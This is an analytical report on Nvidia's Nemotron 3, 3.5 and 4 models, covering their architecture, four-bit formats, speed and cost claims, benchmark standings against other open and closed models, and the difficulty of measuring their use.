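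It is unclear whether this happened with Ultra. Nvidia's June 1, 2026, release listed LangChain's Deep Agents among the harnesses that Ultra was "post-trained for". The technical report lists OpenHands, OpenCode, three other named harnesses and unnamed "custom internal harnesses" as those used in training, but not Deep Agents. Nvidia may have built an imitation of Deep Agents for training, or it may have worded the release loosely.

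### What members contributed to Nemotron 3 Ultra

The members' contributions to Ultra are not publicly known. In its June 1 release, Nvidia gave the coalition general credit for work on Ultra and on new models for safety and speech recognition, so some contributors may not have worked on Ultra. The technical report does not seem to credit the coalition with any dataset, environment or test.

Coalition members are unlikely to have contributed much to Ultra's base model. Nvidia announced Ultra in *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025), three months before the coalition existed, and its newest batch of code for base training runs only to September 2025. Members had more opportunity to contribute to post-training, where Nvidia used at least one dataset from a paper published in March 2026.

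Thinking Machines Lab, a coalition member, published an article about on-policy distillation in 2025, and Nvidia cites it as a basis for the method that combined Ultra's specialists. But the article came out before the coalition formed, and Nvidia could have used it without any partnership.

Members may also have given material that Nvidia cannot discuss. In *NVIDIA Nemotron 3*, the company promised to release only data it has the right to redistribute, and the Ultra report mentions an internal proprietary dataset of science problems without describing its origin. A member's confidential contribution could also have gone into Ultra without its origin being described.

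### Specialising the finished model

Nvidia published Ultra's weights at several stages of training, along with recipes, environments and much of the data, so users can continue from the base model or the finished agent and repeat parts of Nvidia's process with their own material. Nvidia put together a package of this kind for chemists in November 2026, with a Nemotron 3.5 model, an open chemistry dataset and instructions for post-training.

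Specialising a model can improve its performance, though the available figures are promotional. Microsoft, Salesforce and CrowdStrike told Nvidia that post-training existing Nemotron models on their own data had made them up to 60 percent more accurate and up to three times as fast, according to *輝達發表新一代AI模型Nemotron 4 推論吞吐量最高達5倍、明年初登場* (2026), a report in the Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報. These are best-case figures, and the article did not describe the tasks.

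An insurer that trains Nemotron on its claims files could get a model that reads claims well but has become worse at something else, such as refusing dangerous instructions, so it should rerun a broad set of tests after training. The insurer will probably keep its adapted weights private, and Nvidia's next model will benefit from this work only if the insurer chooses to share data or tests.

### The preview of Nemotron 4

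The Nemotron 4 family that Nvidia previewed on December 1, 2026 will have three sizes. Super, meant for general agent work, will come first, in early 2027. Ultra, for harder tasks, and Lightning, for cheap routine ones, will follow on dates Nvidia has not given. IT之家 quoted Briski as describing the family as multimodal, meaning it will handle more than text.

The models have a new architecture. Agents tend to slow down during a long job because the model has to take into account more and more earlier steps and documents. The new design is supposed to maintain its speed, which would also let one chip serve more users at once, 自由時報 reported. Nvidia has not yet explained how the design works.

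Nvidia wrote in the summary of its release that Super "delivers" tokens five times faster with frontier accuracy. Further down, it wrote only that the architecture is "slated to deliver" the highest efficiency in its class. Press reports gave the speedup as "up to" five times, on coding, mathematics and multilingual benchmarks.

Nvidia has not disclosed what the "five times faster" figure is compared with, according to 自由時報. The baseline could be Nemotron 3 Super, a competitor's model of similar size, or a much larger, slower model. The choice greatly affects the result. When Nvidia tested Nemotron 3 Ultra against three named competitors with short inputs and long outputs, it was 5.9 times as fast as GLM-5.1 but only 1.6 times as fast as Qwen-3.5. With long inputs and short outputs, it was slower than Qwen-3.5.

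Outsiders with the necessary hardware can check the speed claim once Nvidia releases the weights. Accuracy is harder to assess in advance because it depends on the finished weights, whereas Nvidia can measure speed on a barely trained model. The members' contributions should matter mainly for accuracy, since the fivefold speed, if it holds up, will come mostly from the architecture and Nvidia's chips.

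## How Nemotron models are designed to run fast on Nvidia chips

Nvidia has described Nemotron 3 Ultra's design in much more detail than Nemotron 4's. Most of Ultra's design is meant to reduce the amount of data moved in and out of memory. For each token, Ultra uses 55 billion of its 550 billion parameters.

### Where the time goes

Each active parameter takes about two operations per token, a multiplication and an addition, so Ultra needs roughly 2 × 55 billion = 110 billion operations to generate one token. *LatentMoE* (Elango, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) puts the peak speed of a GPU in Nvidia's GB200 systems at 10 quadrillion four-bit operations per second. At that speed, the arithmetic for one token takes only about 11 microseconds.

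The chip also has to fetch the weights from its memory. At half a byte each, 55 billion weights come to 27.5 gigabytes, and the same GPU reads at most 8 terabytes per second, so fetching them takes about 3.4 milliseconds. That is roughly 300 times as long as the arithmetic. (Ultra doesn't fit on one GPU, but dividing it among several shortens both times equally.)

Servers get around this by generating tokens for many users at once, so that each fetched weight serves the whole batch. Batch size is limited because each user's session needs its own working memory on the chip. When processing a prompt, the model handles thousands of input tokens together, so each fetched weight is used many times and arithmetic becomes the bottleneck. Ultra's design helps much more with generating output than with processing input, which matters for Nvidia's speed claims.

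### Mamba layers with a little attention

Ultra has 108 layers. Raschka, in *nemotron 3 ultra latent moe*, counts 48 Mamba-2 layers, 48 mixture-of-experts layers and 12 attention layers.

An attention layer stores two lists of numbers, a key and a value, for every token it has processed. For each new token, it calculates a query, compares it with all the stored keys, and combines the values whose keys match best. This lets an insurer's agent find the notice period on page 3 of a lease after reading 400 more pages. But the stored data grows with every token, and the chip has to read all of it to generate the next one.

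A Mamba-2 layer instead keeps a table of fixed size, called the state. It updates the table with each token and then reads its output from it:

new state = α × old state + (key × value)

output = query × new state

Here key × value means multiplying every number in the key by every number in the value, which gives a table of the same shape as the state. The factor α makes older contents fade. The state stays the same size however long the text is, but everything the layer has processed shares that space, so exact wording tends to get lost. Nvidia kept the 12 attention layers for precise recall.

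*Nemotron 3 Ultra* gives the dimensions needed to calculate the saving. Each attention layer has two key-value heads of 128 numbers, so each token adds 2 (key and value) × 2 heads × 128 numbers × 12 layers = 6,144 numbers to the key-value cache. The four-bit release stores each of these numbers in one byte. The table compares Ultra with two hypothetical versions in which attention layers replace all 48 Mamba layers.

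| Design | Attention memory per token | One session of a million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Ultra, 12 attention layers | 6.1 kilobytes | 6.1 gigabytes, plus 0.2 for the Mamba state |
| 60 attention layers | 30.7 kilobytes | 30.7 gigabytes |
| 60 attention layers, eight key-value heads each | 123 kilobytes | 123 gigabytes |

The hybrid design therefore cuts this memory to about a fifth. The further fourfold difference in the last row comes from using few key-value heads, which any developer can do without Mamba. Competitors' actual models may need much less than 123 gigabytes, because some, such as DeepSeek's and Moonshot's, compress the keys and values in another way.

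With short texts, the hybrid can need more memory. The Mamba state has 256 heads × 64 × 128 numbers in each of 48 layers, about 101 million in all. At four bytes each, that is 403 megabytes, as much as the attention layers use for 65,536 tokens. Nvidia halved this by storing each number in two bytes. In tests on the smaller Nemotron 3 Super, ordinary rounding to two bytes lowered accuracy by about 1 percent and made answers 10 percent longer, because each Mamba layer rounds its state again at every token and the errors build up. Nvidia fixed this by rounding up or down at random, with the nearer value more likely, so that the errors mostly cancel out.

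### Experts that work on a shortened token

In each mixture-of-experts layer, a router scores 512 small networks, called experts, and sends the token to the highest-scoring 22. One larger shared expert processes every token. In Nvidia's variant, LatentMoE, the layer compresses the token's 8,192 numbers to 2,048 before the chosen experts process them, then adds up the experts' results and expands the sum back to 8,192 numbers. The router still uses the full-length token.

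Each expert in Ultra consists of two matrices of 2,048 × 5,120 numbers, or about 21 million parameters in total. At full width, it would have 84 million. Ultra has 24,576 experts, which together hold about 515 billion of its 550 billion parameters. For any one token, it uses only about 22 billion of the expert parameters.

Elango and colleagues considered two ways of using the fourfold reduction. A designer can keep the number of active experts the same, which cuts the fetching of expert weights and the traffic between chips to a quarter. Alternatively, the designer can quadruple both the total number of experts and the number activated. This returns fetching and traffic to their original levels but makes the model more accurate, partly because the router has more combinations to choose from. An ordinary layer in their tests used 6 of 128 experts, which allows 5.4 billion combinations, while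 using 22 of 512 allows about 2 × 10³⁸.

The LatentMoE paper recommends using more experts, and Ultra's numbers fit that choice. LatentMoE therefore mainly makes Ultra more accurate at a given speed, not faster. Raschka points out that the compression and expansion steps also add some computation.

The traffic between chips arises because a server spreads the experts over many GPUs, and each token has to travel to the GPUs that hold its experts. For an older Qwen model on 64 GPUs, Elango and colleagues calculated that the traffic would take nine times as long as the experts' arithmetic, assuming peak speeds. Nvidia measured a smaller effect in Ultra, where the traffic took 15 to 20 percent of total running time with long inputs, although that total includes all the layers and Ultra already uses LatentMoE.

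### Guessing several tokens ahead

Ultra also contains a small module, made of one attention layer and one mixture-of-experts layer, that predicts the next few tokens. If the answer so far is "The notice period is three", the module might propose "months from the date". The full model checks all four words in a single pass, keeps those before the first one it rejects, and replaces the rejected word with its own. Nvidia calls this technique multi-token prediction. The checking is strict enough that output quality doesn't suffer.

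Guessing tokens ahead saves time because one fetch of the weights can yield several tokens. Nvidia's best result was a 2.89-fold speedup with six guessed tokens, for a single user on four GPUs. A busy server already uses each fetched weight for a whole batch of requests, and checking wrong guesses wastes computation. Nvidia found that guessing fewer tokens, or none, often worked better on busy servers. An individual user may therefore get an answer much sooner while the server's total output hardly changes.

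### Four-bit numbers

Ultra's 550 billion weights take up 1,100 gigabytes in BF16, a common format that uses 16 bits, or two bytes, per weight. At four bits each, they would take up 275 gigabytes. But four bits can represent very few values. In NVFP4, Nvidia's four-bit format, the values are 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, and their negatives.

To make these usable, NVFP4 gives every block of 16 numbers a shared scaling factor. If the largest weight in a block is 0.3, a factor of 0.05 lets the format store it exactly as 6 × 0.05. A weight of 0.12 in the same block becomes 0.10, the nearest available value. Each factor takes eight bits, or half a bit per weight, which brings the total to about 309 gigabytes.

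The file Nvidia released is larger still, at about 354 gigabytes. Only the 24,576 routed experts are in NVFP4. Nvidia stored the shared experts and most of the Mamba matrices in eight bits and the attention layers in 16. It chose an average of 5.03 bits per weight after trying settings from 4.85 to 7.19. Going from 4.85 to 5.03 raised the score on a long-document test from 62.3 to 64.7, and going higher brought no clear improvement on any test.

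The four-bit weights seem to reduce accuracy only slightly. Ultra scored 47.7 with them and 48.2 at full precision on a combined index from Artificial Analysis, according to *Nvidia's Nemotron Goes Big*, an article by the education company DeepLearning.AI. The four-bit version needs four of Nvidia's current Blackwell GPUs, while the 16-bit version needs eight, according to vLLM (2026), an open-source project whose software runs models on servers. With four-bit weights, the chips also fetch fewer bytes per token, and Blackwell GPUs do four-bit arithmetic faster than 16-bit.

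Nvidia also used NVFP4 for most of the arithmetic in training the base model. Raschka thinks the phrase "pretrained in NVFP4" needs qualifying, because Nvidia kept the last 16 layers and several other parts at higher precision. Nvidia had good reason to do this, because when it tried NVFP4 on the output matrices of the Mamba layers in its smallest model, up to 40 percent of the values became zero, according to *NVIDIA Nemotron 3*.

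To measure how much four-bit training reduced quality, Nvidia continued training from three saved copies of Ultra in BF16, a 16-bit format. The training error was on average less than 0.4 percent lower than with four-bit training, which suggests that the shorter format does little harm. Four-bit training mostly saves Nvidia money. The speed users get comes from the four-bit file, which Nvidia made by converting the finished model.

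### Testing "five times faster" and "30 percent cheaper"

On its developer site, Nvidia advertised Ultra as having five times the throughput of other open models in its class. Ultra's technical report gives it 5.9 times the throughput of GLM-5.1, 4.8 times that of Kimi K2.6 and 1.6 times that of Qwen-3.5. The advertised figure is about right for GLM-5.1 and Kimi K2.6 but far too high for Qwen-3.5.

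These figures describe fully loaded GB200 servers running every model in NVFP4, with about 8,000 tokens of input and 64,000 of output per request. Few agents write eight times as much as they read. Nvidia also explained why Ultra fell behind Qwen-3.5 in the long-input test, which used 50,000 tokens of input and 2,000 of output. The arithmetic needed to process input is proportional to the number of active parameters, and Ultra has 55 billion, 3.2 times Qwen's 17 billion. When a server generates output for a large batch, the tokens in the batch together use nearly all the experts, so total size matters more. Ultra's total size is only 1.39 times Qwen's, and its Mamba layers more than make up for the difference.

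A real agent's workload probably falls between the two tests. The agent reads a lot of text, but a server can store its work on earlier turns and process only what is new.

Nvidia also ran Ultra on its own software, TensorRT-LLM, and the competitors on vLLM, so, as Raschka notes, the comparison measures the model and the software together. The launch chart on vLLM's site doesn't help separate their effects because it uses different conditions, with 10,000 input tokens, 2,000 output tokens and one request at a time.

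Outside tests support Nvidia's claim that Nemotron models are faster, but offer less support for the size of the advantage it claims. Artificial Analysis found Ultra faster than open models of similar size, according to DeepLearning.AI's article. Nvidia also claimed that Nemotron 3 Super had up to 2.2 times the throughput of OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, again with 8,000 input tokens and 64,000 output tokens. In *NVIDIA Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), Artificial Analysis measured an advantage of about 10 percent per GPU, though the workloads may have differed.

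Nvidia attributed its claim of up to 30 percent lower cost to Ultra using fewer tokens than comparable models on two sets of agent tasks, SWE-bench and Terminal-Bench 2.0. Using fewer tokens lowers the bill if the price per token is the same. DeepLearning.AI's article *Nvidia’s Nemotron Goes Big* listed a price of $0.60 per million input tokens and $2.60 per million output tokens. At those prices, an insurer's agent that reads 200,000 tokens and writes 20,000 would cost about 17 cents per job, and a model 30 percent cheaper would save about 5 cents.

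But Ultra solved fewer of the Terminal-Bench tasks in Nvidia's comparison, 54 percent against 67 percent for Kimi K2.6. If each attempt cost 30 percent less with Ultra than with Kimi, each solved task would cost only about 13 percent less. Nvidia's post doesn't make clear whether the 30 percent figure already accounts for failed attempts.

### What changed in Nemotron 3.5

Nvidia released the main 3.5 models between August and October 2026 and kept most of the existing architecture. According to *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), it built 3.5 Super from Nemotron 3 Super and kept the same size. It built Lightning from the small model described in *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), which has about 30 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active, and doesn't use LatentMoE compression in its experts.

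Nvidia then trained each model on a trillion tokens to imitate the predictions of a larger one. Ultra was the teacher for Super, and Nemotron 3 Super was the teacher for Lightning. In its launch post for Lightning, vLLM (2026) named Ultra as the teacher, but the technical report is more specific and names Nemotron 3 Super. Nvidia also added image and video input to Super.

To make the models faster, Nvidia replaced Super's two prediction modules with a single one that runs repeatedly, and gave Lightning a module of its own. Further training improved the guesses, raising the average number of tokens gained per check from 3.8 to 4.6 when the model picks tokens partly at random. For servers with few users, Nvidia released separate guessing models that propose a whole group of tokens in one pass. The one for Super, LiLiCorr, has 1.1 billion parameters and guesses seven tokens at a time.

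Guessing tokens ahead is awkward for Mamba layers because each token overwrites the state, and the server has to restore the earlier state if the full model rejects a guess. With Ultra, the server saved a copy of the state for every guessed token. With a newer method, ReplaySSM, it keeps one older copy and a short list of the inputs since then, and can rebuild the current state from these. If the full model rejects a guess, the server drops that entry from the list. On Super, ReplaySSM raised total throughput by about 5 to 6 percent and each user's speed by 6 to 12 percent.

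Nvidia tested 3.5 Super on a workload much closer to an agent's, with 20 turns over a shared text of 51,200 tokens and 2,048 new tokens in and 1,024 out per turn. One GB200 GPU produced up to 4,856 tokens per second while giving each user at least 50 tokens per second. Under Nvidia's interactive test conditions, Super had 2.34 times the throughput of Qwen3.5-122B and 1.90 times that of Qwen3.8 Flash-Next. Running Super in NVFP4 instead of BF16 multiplied its throughput by 2.43, about half of the up to fivefold gain from NVFP4 that Nvidia had advertised with Ultra.

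Nemotron's speed advantage over Qwen3.5-122B depends heavily on the workload. Nvidia earlier claimed that Nemotron 3 Super, which is the same size as 3.5 Super, had up to 7.5 times Qwen's throughput on the test with short inputs and long outputs. *Nvidia expands Nemotron LLM family with hyper-efficient models for agentic systems* (Dotson, 2026) still described 3.5 Super as nearly five times faster than others in its class, but a factor of about two is a better estimate for agents.

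The same article covers Bolt, a smaller model based on Super for use on a single PC graphics card. It has 74 billion parameters, 9 billion of them active. Nvidia reduced the weights to two bits each, so they take up about 18.5 gigabytes and leave some room for other data on a 24-gigabyte card.

### How much of this works on other chips

Most of the architecture doesn't depend on Nvidia chips. Mamba, attention, experts and multi-token prediction all use multiplications and additions that any AI chip can do, if someone has written efficient code for it. vLLM's *NVIDIA Nemotron 3 Nano 30B A3B BF16* lists two Intel graphics cards as supported hardware for the small Nemotron 3 model, so the mix of Mamba and attention already runs on non-Nvidia hardware. LatentMoE adds only two more matrix multiplications per layer. Its dimensions may suit Nvidia chips best, though, because Elango and colleagues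 based their design rules on the memory speed, four-bit arithmetic and chip-to-chip links of Nvidia's GB200 systems.

NVFP4 is the part that depends most on Nvidia. AMD's competing MI355 chip has no circuits for it. AMD has written software that stores the weights in memory as NVFP4 and converts them to 16 bits just before each multiplication. This preserves the memory saving, but the conversion takes time and the arithmetic runs at 16-bit speed. AMD recommends the method more for checking a model's accuracy than for serving customers.

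Nvidia's older Hopper chips also lack four-bit arithmetic, and Nvidia successfully uses much the same method on them. An eight-chip H100 server has 640 GiB of memory. An eight-bit version of Ultra would leave about 10 GiB free per chip, while the four-bit version leaves about 40 GiB. The extra memory lets the server handle larger batches, and Nvidia found the four-bit version at least as fast in the range it cared about, even with the conversion. So AMD's problem may be partly due to software, which can improve.

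AMD chips are faster with MXFP4, a rival four-bit format. vLLM's *Following the Bottleneck* (2026) describes how engineers tuned another open model, MiniMax-M3, on AMD's MI355X. With 128 simultaneous requests, they raised its output in MXFP4 from 212 to 717 tokens per second per chip. Developers could also convert Ultra's 16-bit weights to MXFP4, but they would have to check the accuracy because the format's scaling factors are coarser than those Nvidia used in training.

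Nvidia released Ultra in BF16 and NVFP4 but not in MXFP4. Some other large open models had broader support at launch. vLLM supported Qwen3.8-2.4T in both four-bit formats, and it supported Muse Spark Open on AMD chips, with initial support for Google's TPUs.

In Ultra's model card, Nvidia (2026) lists only three generations of its own chips as supported hardware. At release, TensorRT-LLM, the software behind the 5.9-fold figure, ran Ultra only on the newest of them, Blackwell. Google's TPUs and Huawei's Ascend chips are not on the list, but both can calculate in BF16, so they could in principle run the 16-bit version, given suitable code for the Mamba layers. It is unclear how fast they would run it.

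An insurer with AMD hardware has a similar option. Eight MI355X chips together have about 2,300 gigabytes of memory, enough for Ultra's 1,100 gigabytes of 16-bit weights with room for users' sessions. But on a busy server, the chips would fetch about three times as many bytes of weights for each batch of tokens as with the four-bit file.

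## How capable and how widely used the Nemotron models are

Nemotron 3 Ultra had a good claim to being the best open-weight model from an American company when Nvidia released it in June 2026. It scored 48 points on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, which averages the results of several tests, compared with 39 for Google's Gemma 4 31B and 33 for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b (Artificial Analysis, *NVIDIA Nemotron 3 Ultra released*, 2026).

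It is harder to call Nemotron 3 Ultra a frontier model. Moonshot AI's open-weight Kimi K2.6 scored 54 on the same scale. The best closed model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, scored 61, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra becomes the smartest open US model*. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, a closed model from November 2025, had also scored 48 on version 4 of the index, so Ultra was at least six months behind the closed models when it was released.

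### The pre-release test

The June index averaged ten tests, and Ultra's results on them were uneven. Gemma 4 31B, which has about one eighteenth as many parameters, scored roughly a point higher on the coding tests. Ultra solved 3 percent of CritPt, a set of physics research problems, which was no more than the much smaller Nemotron 3 Super solved. Ultra did better on office work, scoring about the same as DeepSeek V4 Flash, and it was good at declining to answer factual questions instead of giving wrong answers.

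Artificial Analysis ran these tests in partnership with Nvidia before the release. That gives little reason to doubt the 48 points, because the firm did its own testing and anyone can now download the weights and repeat the public tests. The partnership matters more for speed, because Ultra produced over 400 tokens per second on a pre-release service, but *Nvidia's Nemotron Goes Big* later listed about 183.

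Artificial Analysis also used the pre-release speed to test how much Ultra gets done in a given time. It ran several models on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks, and allowed each model 10, 20, 50 or 100 turns per task. It told the models their limit in advance and warned them as they approached it. To estimate the time per task, it divided the number of output tokens by the model's speed and added the time the tools took. Ultra was the fastest at every limit, and no other model beat it on both score and time. Its lead would be smaller on a host that runs it at half the speed.

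### Why Ultra now scores 12

Artificial Analysis' *Nemotron 3 Ultra 550B A55B* gives the model 12 points on the firm's current index. The firm has replaced most of the tests with harder ones, so scores from different versions of the index can't be compared, and a lower score than in June does not mean that Ultra has become worse.

An earlier revision shows how large the effect can be. When Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced version 4.1 in mid-June, Kimi K2.6 fell from 54 points to 43 and Claude Opus 4.8 from 61 to 56. The gap between them grew from 7 points to 13, although neither model had changed. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that every benchmark is a product of its era and that measuring all past models with a single set of benchmarks is a mistake.

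Version 5 came out on October 27, 2026. It has nine tests in four equally weighted categories: knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge. Tests with private questions or answers make up 60 percent of the weight, which reduces the risk of leaks. The table shows the weights from Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, Ultra's results and the best results that Artificial Analysis (2026) reported at version 5's launch.

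| Test | What the model has to do | Weight | Ultra | Best result in October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase | Office projects, delivered as files | 15% | 880 Elo | 1812 Elo, Claude Sonnet 5.5 |
| AutomationBench-AA | Automate work in business software | 5% | 3.0% | 78%, Gemini 4 Argon |
| GDP.pdf | Answer professional questions about long PDFs | 5% | 5.0% | 33%, Muse Wonder Full |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | Change real open-source software | 15% | 1.1% | 46%, Claude Opus 5.5 |
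| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Complete tasks in a terminal | 10% | 0.5% | 67%, Kimi K3.1 Pro |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | Carry out scientific workflows in a terminal | 15% | 0.0% | 63%, GPT-6 Astra |
| CritPt v2, hard subset | Solve research problems in physics | 10% | 15.0% | 72%, GPT-6 Astra |
| AA-Omniscience, accuracy | Answer factual questions | 10% | 21.2% | Not given separately |
| AA-Omniscience, non-hallucination | Avoid wrong answers when unsure | 5% | 77.4% | Not given separately |
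| HLE-Diamond | Answer very difficult academic questions | 10% | 8.5% | 68%, Claude Opus 5.5 |

Multiplying Ultra's results by the weights shows where its 12 points come from. Non-hallucination contributes 0.05 × 77.4, or about 3.9 points, nearly a third of the total. Factual accuracy adds 2.1 points and physics 1.5. The two coding tests together add only 0.2 of a possible 25 points. (Artificial Analysis has since started using Terminal-Bench 4.1, but Ultra scores 0.5 percent on that too.)

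Ultra probably scored low because the tasks are too hard for it. On Terminal-Bench-Science, most of the open models that Artificial Analysis tested scored below 10 percent. Private questions can't fully explain the low scores, because both Terminal-Bench tests are public and Ultra solved almost nothing on either.

The index probably understates Ultra's usefulness to the insurer from the first section in some ways. The insurer's agent doesn't need to solve physics problems, and Ultra still does well on several older tests that are closer to the job. It scores 79.3 percent on AA-LCR, which tests reasoning over long documents, and 81.4 percent on IFBench, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions. But AA-Briefcase is more worrying for an insurer that wants finished office work. Its Elo ratings, as in chess, come from head-to-head comparisons, here between two models' work. By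 the usual Elo formula, a model rated 932 points lower wins about one comparison in 200.

### The standings in December 2026

The next table puts the models on the version 5 scale. The scores date from between October 27 and December 5.

| Model | Developer | Weights | Score | Behind Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic, US | Closed | 58 | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI, US | Closed | 57 | 1 |
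| Gemini 4 Argon | Google, US | Closed | 50 | 8 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI, China | Open | 46 | 12 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Anthropic, US | Closed | 36 | 22 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | DeepSeek, China | Open | 32 | 26 |
| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai, China | Open | 32 | 26 |
| Inkling 2 Mini | Thinking Machines Lab, US | Open | 20 | 38 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | Nvidia, US | Open | 12 | 46 |
| MiniCPM5-15B-A2.5B | OpenBMB, China | Open | 11 | 47 |

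The gaps to the best closed model may be slightly larger than the table shows, because Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has since taken first place (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Anthropic's best models are expensive to run at full effort, but at low effort Opus 5.5 still scored 35 and cost $0.98 per task, compared with $2.50 for Ultra.

Kimi K3.1 Pro is now the leading open-weight model. Moonshot published the weights on November 5, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, of which about 104 billion are active. Even at half a byte each, the weights would fill 1,400 gigabytes, so most companies would have to pay a host to run the model.

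Kimi holds a similar position in Agent Arena, a ranking based on more than 17,500 sessions in which real users gave agents long tasks. Kimi K3.1 Pro came first among open models and thirteenth overall, behind twelve closed models, according to 凤凰网科技's *月之暗面开源Kimi K3.1 Pro，登顶Agent Arena开放权重模型榜* (2026).

Ultra, Nvidia's largest model, scores well below the median of 24 for open models with more than 150 billion parameters. MiniCPM5, which came out in early December, scores only one point less than Ultra and has 15 billion parameters, about 2.5 billion of them active. Inkling 2 Mini, made by a coalition member, scores 8 points more than Ultra, according to Artificial Analysis' *Nemotron 3 Ultra launch announced* (2026).

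Ultra was six months old by December, and the Nemotron 3.5 models are newer. But 3.5 Super, which Nvidia also calls Super VL, is unlikely to score much higher than Ultra. According to Dotson, Nvidia claimed only that 3.5 Super was comparable to the company's largest reasoning models at one-fifth the size. If that holds on the version 5 tests, 3.5 Super would also score somewhere near 12. That would be an achievement for its size, though still far behind GLM-5.3.

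The small Nemotron 3.5 Lightning improved more clearly on the model it replaced. Artificial Analysis (2026) measured its score on Terminal-Bench 2.1 at 24 percent, compared with 7 percent for Nemotron 3 Nano. Lightning also did better than Nemotron 3 Super on a test of office work. Ultra scores much higher on Terminal-Bench 2.1, at 53.9 percent, so Lightning is best suited to simple steps that an agent repeats many times.

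### Meta and the other American open models

Nvidia lost its lead among American open models on October 15, 2026, if not before. That day Meta released Muse Spark Open, which has 816 billion parameters, 42 billion of them active. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) made the same claim for it that had been made for Ultra in June. Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, agreed that it was the strongest American open model "by quite some margin".

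Its published score comes from the version of the index before version 5, so it can't go in the table above. On that older scale it scored 39, level with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and behind GLM-5.3 (45) and MiMo-V2.6-Pro (46), according to 智东西's *刚刚，美国最强开源模型发布！放中国只能排第七？* (2026). It probably scored 32 or less on version 5, because twelve days after its release Artificial Analysis named DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3 the best models with published weights.

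Two coalition members also announced strong models that week. Mistral Large 4 scored 38 points on the older scale, one fewer than Muse Spark Open. Reflection presented its first model, Beam. Neither company had published its model's weights by October 17. Lambert wrote that without Muse Spark Open and Beam, more than twenty Chinese open models would have been better than the best Western one. He thought the two releases had cut the gap between the best American and Chinese open models roughly in half.

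Nvidia was already missing from the leading group in July, when Artificial Analysis (2026) counted six labs with a model above 50 on version 4.1: Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, SpaceX's AI division, and two Chinese developers of open models, Moonshot and Z.ai. Kimi K3 was only three points behind the leader, so a model with open weights could evidently get close to the frontier.

### The gap in months

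A gap in points is hard to interpret, so several analysts have measured it in time instead. They take an open model's score and look up when a closed model first reached it. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) found on December 3 that Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Ergo, an open-weight model from Amazon, was 177.

Dborin (2026), in *Prediction*, had used the same method in June on the Intelligence Index. The gap had been shrinking since 2024, and a straight line through the data reached zero on December 3, 2026, the day Raschka found Kimi three months behind. Dborin did not take the prediction very seriously, because when he repeated the calculation on 18 separate benchmarks, the average gap stayed almost constant at just under five months. He noted that much of the models' improvement had been in coding, so an index that weights coding heavily can make open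 models appear to be catching up in general.

A Mozilla report put Chinese open models about four months behind, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Estimates therefore put the best open models three to five months behind, with Chinese models leading the group.

Ultra was at least six months behind closed models at release, based on the June tests and a comparison with Gemini 3 Pro. Nvidia has not released a larger model since, so by December Ultra matched closed models from about a year earlier on those tests. This may understate the gap, because Ultra does much worse on the newer tests of long tasks.

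Version 5 also widened the gap between the leader and the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from 3 points on version 4.3 to 12 points. The largest differences were on Terminal-Bench-Science and HLE-Diamond, where Kimi scored 34 and 37 percent and the leaders scored 63 and 68. The wider gap may be due to tuning to the older tests, or closed models may be better at the particular skills the new tests require, but the scores alone aren't enough to tell which.

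### Results after specialisation

General rankings matter less to a company that post-trains a model for one job. Nvidia's best evidence that Nemotron models suit this use is that Microsoft, Salesforce and CrowdStrike reported accuracy gains of up to 60 percent on their own data.

If the 60 percent gain is relative, a model that used to answer 10 questions in 100 correctly would now answer 16, while one that answered 50 would now answer 80. Only the second might be good enough to use without a person checking every answer. A small specialised model can be the right choice for a narrow task, but the gain was measured against existing Nemotron models before post-training, so it doesn't show whether a post-trained Qwen or an ordinary closed model would have done better.

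NVIDIA has given outside researchers LitmusBench v0.2, a dataset of nearly 50,000 chemistry questions, such as how well a molecule dissolves or how the human body processes it. The questions draw partly on experimental data from drug discovery, so the answers don't depend on another model's output. Researchers can use the dataset both to train a model and to test it, though a model trained on thousands of these questions may improve much less on other kinds of chemistry problems.

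Three life science companies, Lila Sciences, Terray Therapeutics and Therna, are using and customising Nemotron 3.5 Super for tasks such as extracting chemical knowledge from documents, planning experiments and designing laboratory protocols. A percentage score for such work is hard to interpret without knowing how the answers were graded. If Lila's model proposes recipes for a new material, for example, a grader could compare them with published recipes, or a chemist could try to make the material. The chemist's test would be much stronger evidence. With either method, readers also need the unmodified model's score on the same recipes to see how much the customisation helped.

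### Measuring use

It is much harder to measure how many people use Nemotron than how well it performs. Nvidia can count the requests to its own service, but when a company runs a downloaded model on its own servers, nobody outside that company sees the traffic.

Download counts are the easiest figures to find but among the least informative. Hugging Face counts requests for certain files in a model's folder, whatever their purpose. If the insurer has 20 servers that each download the model again at a weekly restart, that one customer adds 1,040 downloads a year. A hosting company might download the same model once and use it to serve a million people. People who try a model for ten minutes and never open it again also add to the count. So do automated software tests, and a sudden rise may mean only that somebody has added the model to a popular test script.

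Traffic on hosting services is a better measure because it counts the tokens a model processed. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many hosts, publishes these counts by model. They cover only its own customers, who are mostly developers and can switch models by changing one line of code. They exclude usage by a company with a long contract at a cloud provider and usage on the insurer's servers. Token counts also give agents much more weight than people asking short questions.

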